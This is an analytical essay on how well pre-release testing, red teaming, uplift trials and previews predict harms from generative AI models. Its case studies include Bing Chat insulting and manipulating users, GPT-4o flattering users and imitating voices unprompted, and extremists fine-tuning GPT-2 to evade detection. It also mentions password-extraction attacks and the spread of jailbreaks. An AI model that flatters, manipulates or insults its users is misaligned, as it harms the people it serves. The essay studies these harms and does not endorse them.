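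The method first estimates the elicitation probability of every test query, either by running the query many times or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. It then converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions these top scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

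Some invented numbers show how a developer could predict a failure it has never seen. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then produce the harm about once in 460 tries, the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60, and the riskiest in a million about once in 15.

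Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These results are impressive for predictions of something that hasn't happened, but a factor of ten is a large error if a decision depends on whether to expect 100 harms or 1,000. Most of the tests also measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, although it could give the same information in many other words.

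They tested extrapolations of up to a factor of 1,000, but going from a preview of 10,000 uses to 100 million is a factor of 10,000. They think the line would hold beyond the range they tested, and it may.

The method's assumptions about future users are a bigger problem for a trusted-partner preview. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They suggest that developers could collect suitable queries from past use or a small beta test. Partners' queries would be a poor substitute. A line fitted to an education company's lesson scripts forecasts the worst of a hundred million lesson scripts, but the concern is about other uses of the model.

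This assumption appears to matter in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, and scored each prompt by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. One explanation is that the test set lacked a rare kind of input. The line would then describe only the common kinds, and fitting it more carefully would not reveal the rare one.

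In an experiment designed to show this, users try to extract a secret password from a model. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. In another version, the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts came from the others, which is roughly what vetting does. The average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

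Their remedy is to retrain the model until its worst failures fall on the line. This cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. It worked nearly as well when the test prompts were all mild, but only because the training had included samples of harsher ones. A developer that has those samples already knows much of what it hoped the preview would reveal. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

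Other extensions make the measurements more efficient but don't help predict who the users will be. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately corrupted copy of the model, which produces harmful answers more readily, then reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. They also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a partner's phrasing may matter as much as its purpose. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour, such as endlessly long replies, without access to a model's internals. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues calculate this probability over artificial prompts, and say explicitly that it does not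 estimate how common the behaviour will be in real use.

### Replaying the public's conversations

OpenAI can test an unreleased model on a sample of public use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply from each and had the new model write another. They counted how often the new replies showed misbehavior and compared those rates with the rates they saw after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

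This deals with much of the selection problem, because the people in those conversations were ordinary, unvetted users. For everyday chatbot misbehaviour, it is probably better evidence than a partner preview, but it can still be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times in 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame this mainly on differences between the simulation and the live service. They suspect the biggest difference was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the setup that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. For the same model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous release, though they were better for the behaviours that changed most.

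Replay can also miss rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. The chance of catching it is 9.5%, the same as in the 10,000-use preview example, because both samples are one-tenth the size at which one failure would be expected on average.

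The sample also leaves out temporary chats and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. People with something to hide may be more likely to use temporary chats or opt out of training. Replayed conversations also contain only what people asked an older model, so a developer with a new kind of product, such as one that can clone a grandson's voice, has no relevant conversations to replay.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

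Drug regulators have worked within these limits for decades. The US regulator, the FDA, generally recommends that drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening be tested on 1,500 people before approval, with 300 to 600 of them taking the drug for six months and 100 for a year (*Premarketing Risk Assessment*, 2005). By the rule of three, if none of the 1,500 has a given side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 500. For effects that take a year to appear, the bound is about 3 in 100, because only 100 people take the drug for that long. The FDA accepts that no trial programme can be big enough to find every risk, and expects some to emerge only once thousands or millions of patients take the drug.

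Downing and colleagues (2017) found in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* that, of 222 new drugs and biological treatments the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% had a safety event after approval. *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports 123 events: 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and only 3 withdrawals from the market. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, far longer than any preview of a generative model is likely to run.

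*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of the 52 cancer drugs that won such approval from 2011 to 2020, or 69%. That count includes ordinary new warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52, or 23%. The gap between the 69% and Downing and colleagues' figure therefore doesn't show that accelerated approval doubled the harm, although they did find more events among drugs approved that way.

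The comparison suggests that a product can pass an honest, careful trial and still turn out to have a serious problem. Drug trials also have advantages that previews lack. Doctors follow each patient, whereas a cloned voice may harm someone unknown to both the partner and the developer. Trials also often have a control group. The FDA notes that a few cases of severe liver injury can be meaningful without one, because such injuries rarely occur spontaneously, but that a rise in something already common needs a comparison. Phone fraud is already common, so a handful of scams among a voice tool's users would not show whether the tool had increased fraud.

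The comparison fails most seriously for people who adapt in order to cause harm. A drug's rate of liver damage is much the same in its third year on sale as in its first, and patients do not try to raise it. Opioids are a partial exception, since some users learn to crush pills meant for swallowing, but they mostly endanger themselves. With a generative model, p itself can change, and no number of earlier harmless uses would measure the new rate. For example, one user in 100,000 might find a jailbreak on Monday and post it, and by Friday one in 100 might be using it.

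## Can partners who promise not to misuse a model show how others will?

Vetting keeps most malicious people out of a preview, and the terms of access make any who remain hard to detect. OpenAI's Voice Engine partners promised not to impersonate anyone without consent. Partners who kept that promise gave OpenAI no evidence about impersonation, and any who broke it would have had every reason to hide it, so OpenAI would have seen roughly what it would see if nobody ever misused the model.

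An honest partner may still break a rule by mistake, perhaps by misjudging what a speaker agreed to, and the developer can learn from that. But the mistakes of careful firms are a poor guide to what a fraudster would try on purpose.

A developer can get around this by excusing some people from the promise. It can hire red teamers, run an uplift trial with volunteers, or watch what ordinary people do with the model. There is now some evidence on all three.

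### Hiring people to play the attacker

In March 2024, the month it announced the Voice Engine preview, OpenAI also began a much bigger exercise, red teaming GPT-4o. By late June, more than 100 outside testers had worked on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, and their fields included child safety, finance, persuasion and biometrics.

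Ten testers began with unfinished versions of the model, in conversations limited to a single exchange. Thirty then tested versions with early safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases, the final one using the real iPhone app. The testers looked for new risks, including fraud and impersonation, and tried to break the safeguards as OpenAI developed them.

One finding closely matched the worry about Voice Engine. In rare cases, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) credits red teamers with discovering this. OpenAI trained the model to keep to its preset voices and added a second program that checks the output in real time and stops the reply if the voice is wrong. In OpenAI's own tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation. Four or five of every 100 alarms were false, and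 OpenAI acknowledged that the program might be cutting off more non-English conversations than necessary.

The exercise changed the product, but the testers had found a malfunction that a partner using the model for ordinary business might also have run into, given enough conversations. They didn't discover the deliberate version of the same harm, in which someone uploads a clip of a stranger and asks for a speech in that voice. OpenAI described that as very similar to the risks it had already identified with Voice Engine, and dealt with it by allowing only preset voices. It called the malfunction rare but didn't publish how often it happened, or whether ordinary users would have found it as quickly.

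OpenAI also used Voice Engine as a testing tool. Most existing safety tests were written for text, so OpenAI had Voice Engine read them aloud to GPT-4o, partly in 27 English voices collected from speakers in many countries. The model's safety behaviour didn't vary with the voice. This method makes it easy to repeat an attack thousands of times, but OpenAI warned that synthetic speech may lack the background noise, interruptions and tones of voice of a real conversation, all of which are common in scam calls.

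A red team's findings also seem to depend on who is in it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. Testers recruited online or at public events had little time, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Handpicked experts explored different harms in more detail. Exercises that used language models as attackers rated the replies with classifiers trained on existing datasets, which cover only some types of offensive text.

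The six cases suggest that expertise matters, but they can't show how much of the difference came from it, because the experts also had more time and sometimes a version of the model without safeguards. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model and the same number of hours to different groups, for example fraud investigators, linguists and teenagers, and compare the results.

Experts may not be the better guide to misuse, either. A tester from the crowd who is short of time and takes the easiest route may be a fairly realistic guide to what most misusers will do. Feffer and colleagues treat the crowd's habit of going for easy harms as a weakness because harder attacks may go completely untested, and they are right if the aim is to find the worst thing a model can do.

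In the same paper, Feffer and colleagues ask whether red teaming is "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what a developer must report afterwards. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, though one of those released all 38,961 of its attacks. They conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on theatre. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, and the GPT-4o case supports this. However, outsiders can rarely tell whether an exercise was effective.

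Later work hasn't settled the question. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes attacks on whole products rather than on models alone, and acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red teaming works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most efforts still focus on technical flaws in models. OpenAI has since also used automated attackers, in the 2026 preview of GPT-5.6, which a later section covers.

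The results of such tests can also go unpublished. About 40 researchers attacked AI systems for two days at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to break them, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The exercise was part of a NIST programme, but NIST never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure. Even with the full list, a developer would not know which attacks a criminal would bother to use.

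### Measuring how much the model helps

A red teamer can show that a model will assist with something harmful. Uplift trials directly address the separate question of whether that assistance makes a difference to someone who lacks the skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked independently on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence.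 Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to pick. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The specialists and practised forecasters surveyed by the researchers had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. They had reason to expect a gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Yet participants both with and without models named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

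This result doesn't prove that the models were no help, because so few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

There were also signs that models helped with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69% of those with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models hindered people.

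One explanation for the poor result was that laboratory work depends on practical know-how that text can't convey. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice also contributed. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which anyone can do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Many had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked.

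Twelve people completed that task, which is 21% of the 56 and 41% of the 29. The lower figure suggests that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the higher figure probably overstates the novices' ability, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it only as an upper estimate. They also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better. If they are right, a repeat of the trial would probably show more uplift.

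A trial's result may therefore go out of date quickly. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, so its figures describe only the models of mid-2025. An eight-week laboratory trial also takes longer than some previews, including the one OpenAI planned for GPT-5.6, so a developer would have to start it well before partners got access to the model.

Trials on a computer are quicker, and their results look quite different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices with the internet alone. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The exception was a test of long written answers in virology, on which the two groups scored about the same.

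The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. A trial that enrols only beginners could therefore miss the people a model helps most.

At least one developer has run a small trial before a launch. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an unreleased version of Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The company scored the plans against 14 things a workable protocol should contain, and nobody did any laboratory work. This comparison suits a release decision because it tests what Beam would add to the help people could get from another model. Reflection concluded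 that neither model gives novices material help, and cited its small sample and one extreme score as reasons for not concluding more. Those are better reasons for calling the trial inconclusive. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Even a perfect uplift trial would show only what people could do with a model, and the developer would still have to guess how many would want to misuse it. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial with only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought that much of the danger comes from sources other than novices with chatbots, such as accidents and trained scientists.

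A trial of a voice cloner using impersonation calls would be far easier. Each call takes minutes, and the researcher knows by the end whether the impersonation worked, so a few hundred calls would fit into a preview.

### Watching ordinary users

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme is the most systematic attempt to test AI with ordinary users as well as attackers. The pilot described earlier combined the three levels of testing in NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024): model testing with fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications.

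The pilot used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. A television guide had to avoid revealing plot twists, much as another system might have to protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect a user's diet, which stood in for avoiding problems with personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid inventing places and routes, which stood in for avoiding more serious falsehoods.

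The overall scores given near the start of this reference combined broken rules with complaints about dull or dated answers, but NIST also published the component scores. Its trained annotators scored each application for guardrail violations, either giving out something forbidden or withholding something allowed. Higher scores are worse, and the maximum is 10.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
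|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

On this narrower measure, the attackers did more damage than the ordinary users every time. The ordinary users' sessions revealed more about quality, because all three applications padded their answers much more in those sessions and two gave more out-of-date information. The pilot therefore supports using red teaming to assess misuse and field tests to assess everyday failures.

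The television guide's field test also suggests that partners may report no problems because they can't detect them. On the whole, the testers firmly disagreed that the guide had revealed spoilers, which gave it a risk score of zero. Annotators who read the same kind of sessions gave it 3.26 for violations. A viewer who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, and no user can see what an application has wrongly withheld.

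These numbers rest on very little data. The example scores in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) come from 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 sessions, and don't yet account for measurement error. In one uncalibrated count of violations, the annotators couldn't decide in 111 of 741 cases, and those cases concerned recipes, holidays and television.

NIST also told its field testers what to do, a limit that more testers wouldn't remove. Someone assigned to plan a dinner was not going to attempt fraud. Testers had a free session before each task, but the instructions suggested using it to learn about a hobby or a favourite topic. NIST hopes that field tests with large numbers of interactions will show how often, and for whom, an application does good or harm. Such tests would be valuable for studying accidental harm. To learn about misuse from ordinary users, an evaluator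 would have to let them keep the tool for weeks, choose their own purposes and forget that anyone was watching, which is close to a public release.

### What misusers did when they had the tools

Each method can be compared with a record of real cases. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used what the tools could already do, and most needed little technical skill. Attacks on the models themselves came almost entirely from researchers. The paper found only two real-world cases, one of which was a tool that artists use to stop AI companies from training on their pictures.

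Impersonation was the most common tactic, and half of the instances involved audio. The most common goal was to sway public opinion (27%), followed by making money (21%) and fraud (18%). In one case, scammers imitated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and obtained a $25 million transfer.

The table compares these cases with what each method could have foreseen. The entries are inferences from how the methods work.

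| Reported misuse | Red teaming | Uplift trial | Field test with ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked recordings of politicians | Likely, if a tester thinks of it | Could measure whether listeners believe them | Unlikely |
| Scam calls in a familiar voice | Likely | Well suited, since success is easy to measure | Unlikely |
| Sexual images of real people | Likely | Adds little, since the tools plainly make it easy | Unlikely while people know they are being watched |
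| Mass-produced junk books and articles | Unlikely, since there may be no safeguard to break | Only if it measures time and cost | Possible, if people choose their own tasks |
| Political messages in a candidate's own cloned voice | Unlikely, for the same reason | Adds little | Possible |

Red teaming works best for the most obviously harmful uses. Even there, it would have listed the uses without showing how common each one was, which a developer with limited staff needs to know. A team that spent its time on clever jailbreaks would have prepared for attacks that rarely appear in the record.

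Uplift trials work where lack of skill is the obstacle to misuse. It wasn't the obstacle for junk books, since anyone can write a bad book, and the tools only reduced the time and money needed. Marchal and colleagues argue that generative AI has mainly changed the costs and incentives of manipulating information. A trial that counts successes will miss time savings unless it also records how long participants take.

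Trusted partners might have been useful for the last row of the table. Some of the reported uses break no terms of service and involve no obvious malice. Politicians have cloned their own voices to address voters in languages they don't speak, and activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to lobby the US Congress. A Voice Engine partner could have made recordings like the politicians' without breaking any promises, provided that listeners knew the voice was artificial. Including a campaign consultant or an advocacy group in the preview could have raised the question of whether the terms were strict enough, but OpenAI's named partners included neither.

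The record of reported misuse is also incomplete, because journalists report what is dramatic and competent fraud may never be discovered. Jailbreaks and covert operations are therefore probably more common than two cases suggest. The record also reflects the tools people had at the time. Cyberattacks made up about 1% of the goals that Marchal and colleagues counted, but by 2026 a model's hacking ability determined whether it counted as a covered frontier model in the United States.

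## What did earlier previews find, and what appeared only after release?

Developers have been holding back generative models for testing since 2019, so some early findings can now be compared with what happened after release. Five cases are documented well enough for this comparison: GPT-2, the image generator DALL-E 2, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an update to GPT-4o, and the video generator Sora with its successor Sora 2. GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 came closest to a trusted-partner preview. In the other three, the people who saw the model early included staff, ordinary users or a very large group of testers.

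### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, the company worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It therefore released four versions, from smallest to largest (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), came out in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

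Meanwhile, OpenAI made research agreements with four institutions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the output. The group was tiny, but unlike Voice Engine's partners, its members had the job of studying the model's risks.

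The Cornell researchers first had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and picked out the most readable results. People found the 355-million-parameter version's samples credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, much the same as real articles. For a second survey, the researchers didn't hand-pick the samples, and people rated credibility out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. OpenAI said the small difference between the top two scores made it more inclined to publish the largest model.

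That reasoning is sound but incomplete. The 774-million-parameter version was already public, and a slightly more convincing one would add little. But Solaiman and colleagues also report that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best outputs, which are the ones a propagandist would use. The first survey suggests that the difference was small even among hand-picked samples, though it used few of them.

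Middlebury's researchers trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the copies produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. The extra training also helped the text get past an existing detector. But that detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even 1 or 2% of an account's posts, that was reason to suspect the account.

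OpenAI built its own detector, which was right about 95% of the time, but said this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. If 100 posts in a hypothetical set of 10,000 are machine-written and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, it will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human-written ones.

OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November it had seen some talk of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for it. OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues added that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and that several governments had experimented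 with the model.

Releasing progressively larger versions of the model gave OpenAI evidence that a partners-only preview does not provide. From August, anyone with bad intentions could use a version almost as convincing as the one OpenAI was still withholding. The lack of visible misuse was therefore evidence about real misusers, or at least those who talk publicly.

It's harder to tell how much any of this affected the decision. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could plausibly change the plan to release the largest model. Middlebury then showed that extremists could use GPT-2 to make propaganda, but OpenAI kept to its plan, and it isn't clear what finding would have been bad enough to change it. OpenAI also had reasons to go ahead that didn't depend on what the partners found: larger language models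 had come out since August, students at Brown University had published a similar model, and OpenAI wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

OpenAI was broadly right about GPT-2 and what would follow. It expected misuse to become more likely as outputs became more reliable, and it warned that an easy-to-use interface could let unskilled people do harm. By 2023 and 2024, Marchal and colleagues were recording junk books and articles mass-produced with much better tools. No number of preview partners could have observed this harm in 2019, because it depended on models that did not exist yet.

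### DALL-E 2: a low rate of violations, under strict rules

DALL-E 2 turns a written description into an image. In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red team it, and one of their main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI agreed and began the preview in April. Early on, about 400 people had access, including OpenAI's employees and board members as well as academics and creative professionals the company had picked. They could not use the images commercially.

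By 18 May, users had made more than 3 million images. According to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022), OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. The confirmed rate was below about 15 in 100,000, so even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed violations.

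The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* called the result very positive, but described the 0.05% as a share of all generated images. OpenAI's figure, however, leaves out images from forbidden requests that users only looked at.

OpenAI's rules also kept some of the most important risks out of view. Jang writes that the company had asked early users not to share realistic images that included faces, and that it believed this had limited harm. It probably had, but the preview could reveal little about deceptive pictures of people, one of the main worries about an image generator, while its users were avoiding realistic faces. Users also had a reason not to test the system's limits, because DALL-E 2 refused descriptions that broke the rules and warned that repeated attempts could lead to the loss of their accounts (NPR, 2022). The low rate therefore comes from hand-picked users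 who had a restricted tool and risked losing a scarce account.

OpenAI relaxed the rule on faces in June, about a month before it moved to a larger beta on 20 July. That left some time to see what people did with faces while access was still limited.

A year earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral board decide who receives early access, so that auditors could share unflattering outputs without fear of losing that access. The proposal would also widen the range of uses that testers try, since a developer tends to invite people whose plans it already understands. But it would not change the developer's rules for testers. If a neutral board had picked an investigative journalist to test DALL-E 2, OpenAI would still have asked the journalist not to share faces.

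The preview was more useful on bias. OpenAI already knew about the problem, and its document on the model's risks showed stereotyped pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that early users then flagged sensitive and biased images, which helped OpenAI develop and evaluate a technique for making the people in its images more diverse. Friendly users are good at finding this bias because it appears in response to innocent prompts.

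Five months after the preview began, 1.5 million users were making 2 million images a day and OpenAI dropped the waiting list, according to phpfastnews' *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2024). These users made as many images in a day and a half as the early users had made by mid-May. At the preview's confirmed violation rate, 2 million images a day would include up to 300 violations, though the unvetted public may well have broken the rules more often.

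One of the larger risks lay outside DALL-E 2. OpenAI had warned in its risk document that even a harmless preview might motivate others to invest in similar technology. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of the company's researchers were eager to release the model because rivals were catching up. Later in 2022 a rival, Stability AI, began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company first offered the model only on hosted servers, but somebody leaked its weights (the trained parameters) 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computer, where no company can filter their requests or close their account.

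Stability AI would probably have built its model without OpenAI's example. But OpenAI ran the preview even though it foresaw that rivals would follow. If it had tested DALL-E 2 for longer, it still would not have learned what people would do with a competitor's unrestricted model.

### Bing Chat: what a million testers found, and one user had already reported

In February 2023, Microsoft gave selected testers a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The testers came from more than 169 countries, and Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, soon said there were about a million of them. This was much closer to an open beta than to a trusted-partner preview.

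Within days, the chatbot had told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that it loved him and that he did not really love his wife. It had also insulted Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or slip into a tone its designers did not intend. Microsoft said this happened because the model lost track of which question it was answering and tended to copy the user's tone. It also admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chat for social entertainment. Meanwhile, 71% of users were giving the answers a thumbs up.

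Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found what they wanted within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Within days, many testers were asking for the return of longer chats.

Microsoft found this with a million testers. It said in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, went further and told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

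That is hard to believe. By the detection formula, about 300 randomly chosen conversations would have a 95% chance of including a kind that makes up 1% of the total. A laboratory could also simply pay someone to talk to the chatbot about their marriage for two hours. Microsoft seems not to have realized that anybody would want to talk to a search engine like that. A preview can bring such a use to light, but a few dozen people with free time might have done so just as well.

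One user may have received hostile replies months earlier. Microsoft had been testing an earlier chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India since late 2020. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that on 23 November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed" and told him nobody would listen if he reported it. *Fortune*, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled what Roose and others later saw. A data specialist who found the thread thought the Microsoft representative answering it had no idea what was going on.

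Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that the company had spent months trying to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. If that is right, someone at Microsoft knew about the problem before the launch, because an earlier test with fewer people had revealed it. Microsoft itself said that what it learned from Sydney had informed the new preview. Its engineers may have thought they had solved the problem, or they may have judged it too rare to delay the launch. Microsoft (2023) nevertheless described its methods for finding harms before release as "state-of-the-art".

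The February preview led to a quick change in the product before general availability, as a preview should, but its million testers were themselves exposed to the harm. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release something that would interact with so many people. Mehdi responded to such worries by saying that the bad cases were "a handful" among a million. That comparison understates the problem, because most of the million were looking things up. NPR's reporters and many other testers had strange experiences, which suggests that the failure was fairly common among people who had long and personal conversations.

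### GPT-4o: the testers who thought something was off

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

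OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, which it described a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated evaluations measured the model's abilities and some of its behaviour. Safety evaluations, the ones that could block a launch, concentrated on harm by malicious users. Staff experienced in designing models spent time talking to it, which the company called "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

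The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not call it flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the evaluations and the A/B test, and later called this "the wrong call".

This is probably the most instructive of the five cases, because the usual excuses for a failed preview don't apply. The people in the A/B test were ordinary users, so vetting had not distorted the sample. The harm was common enough that OpenAI noticed it within two days, and it did not depend on criminals. A small group of people who used the model before release sensed the problem, but the company released the update anyway.

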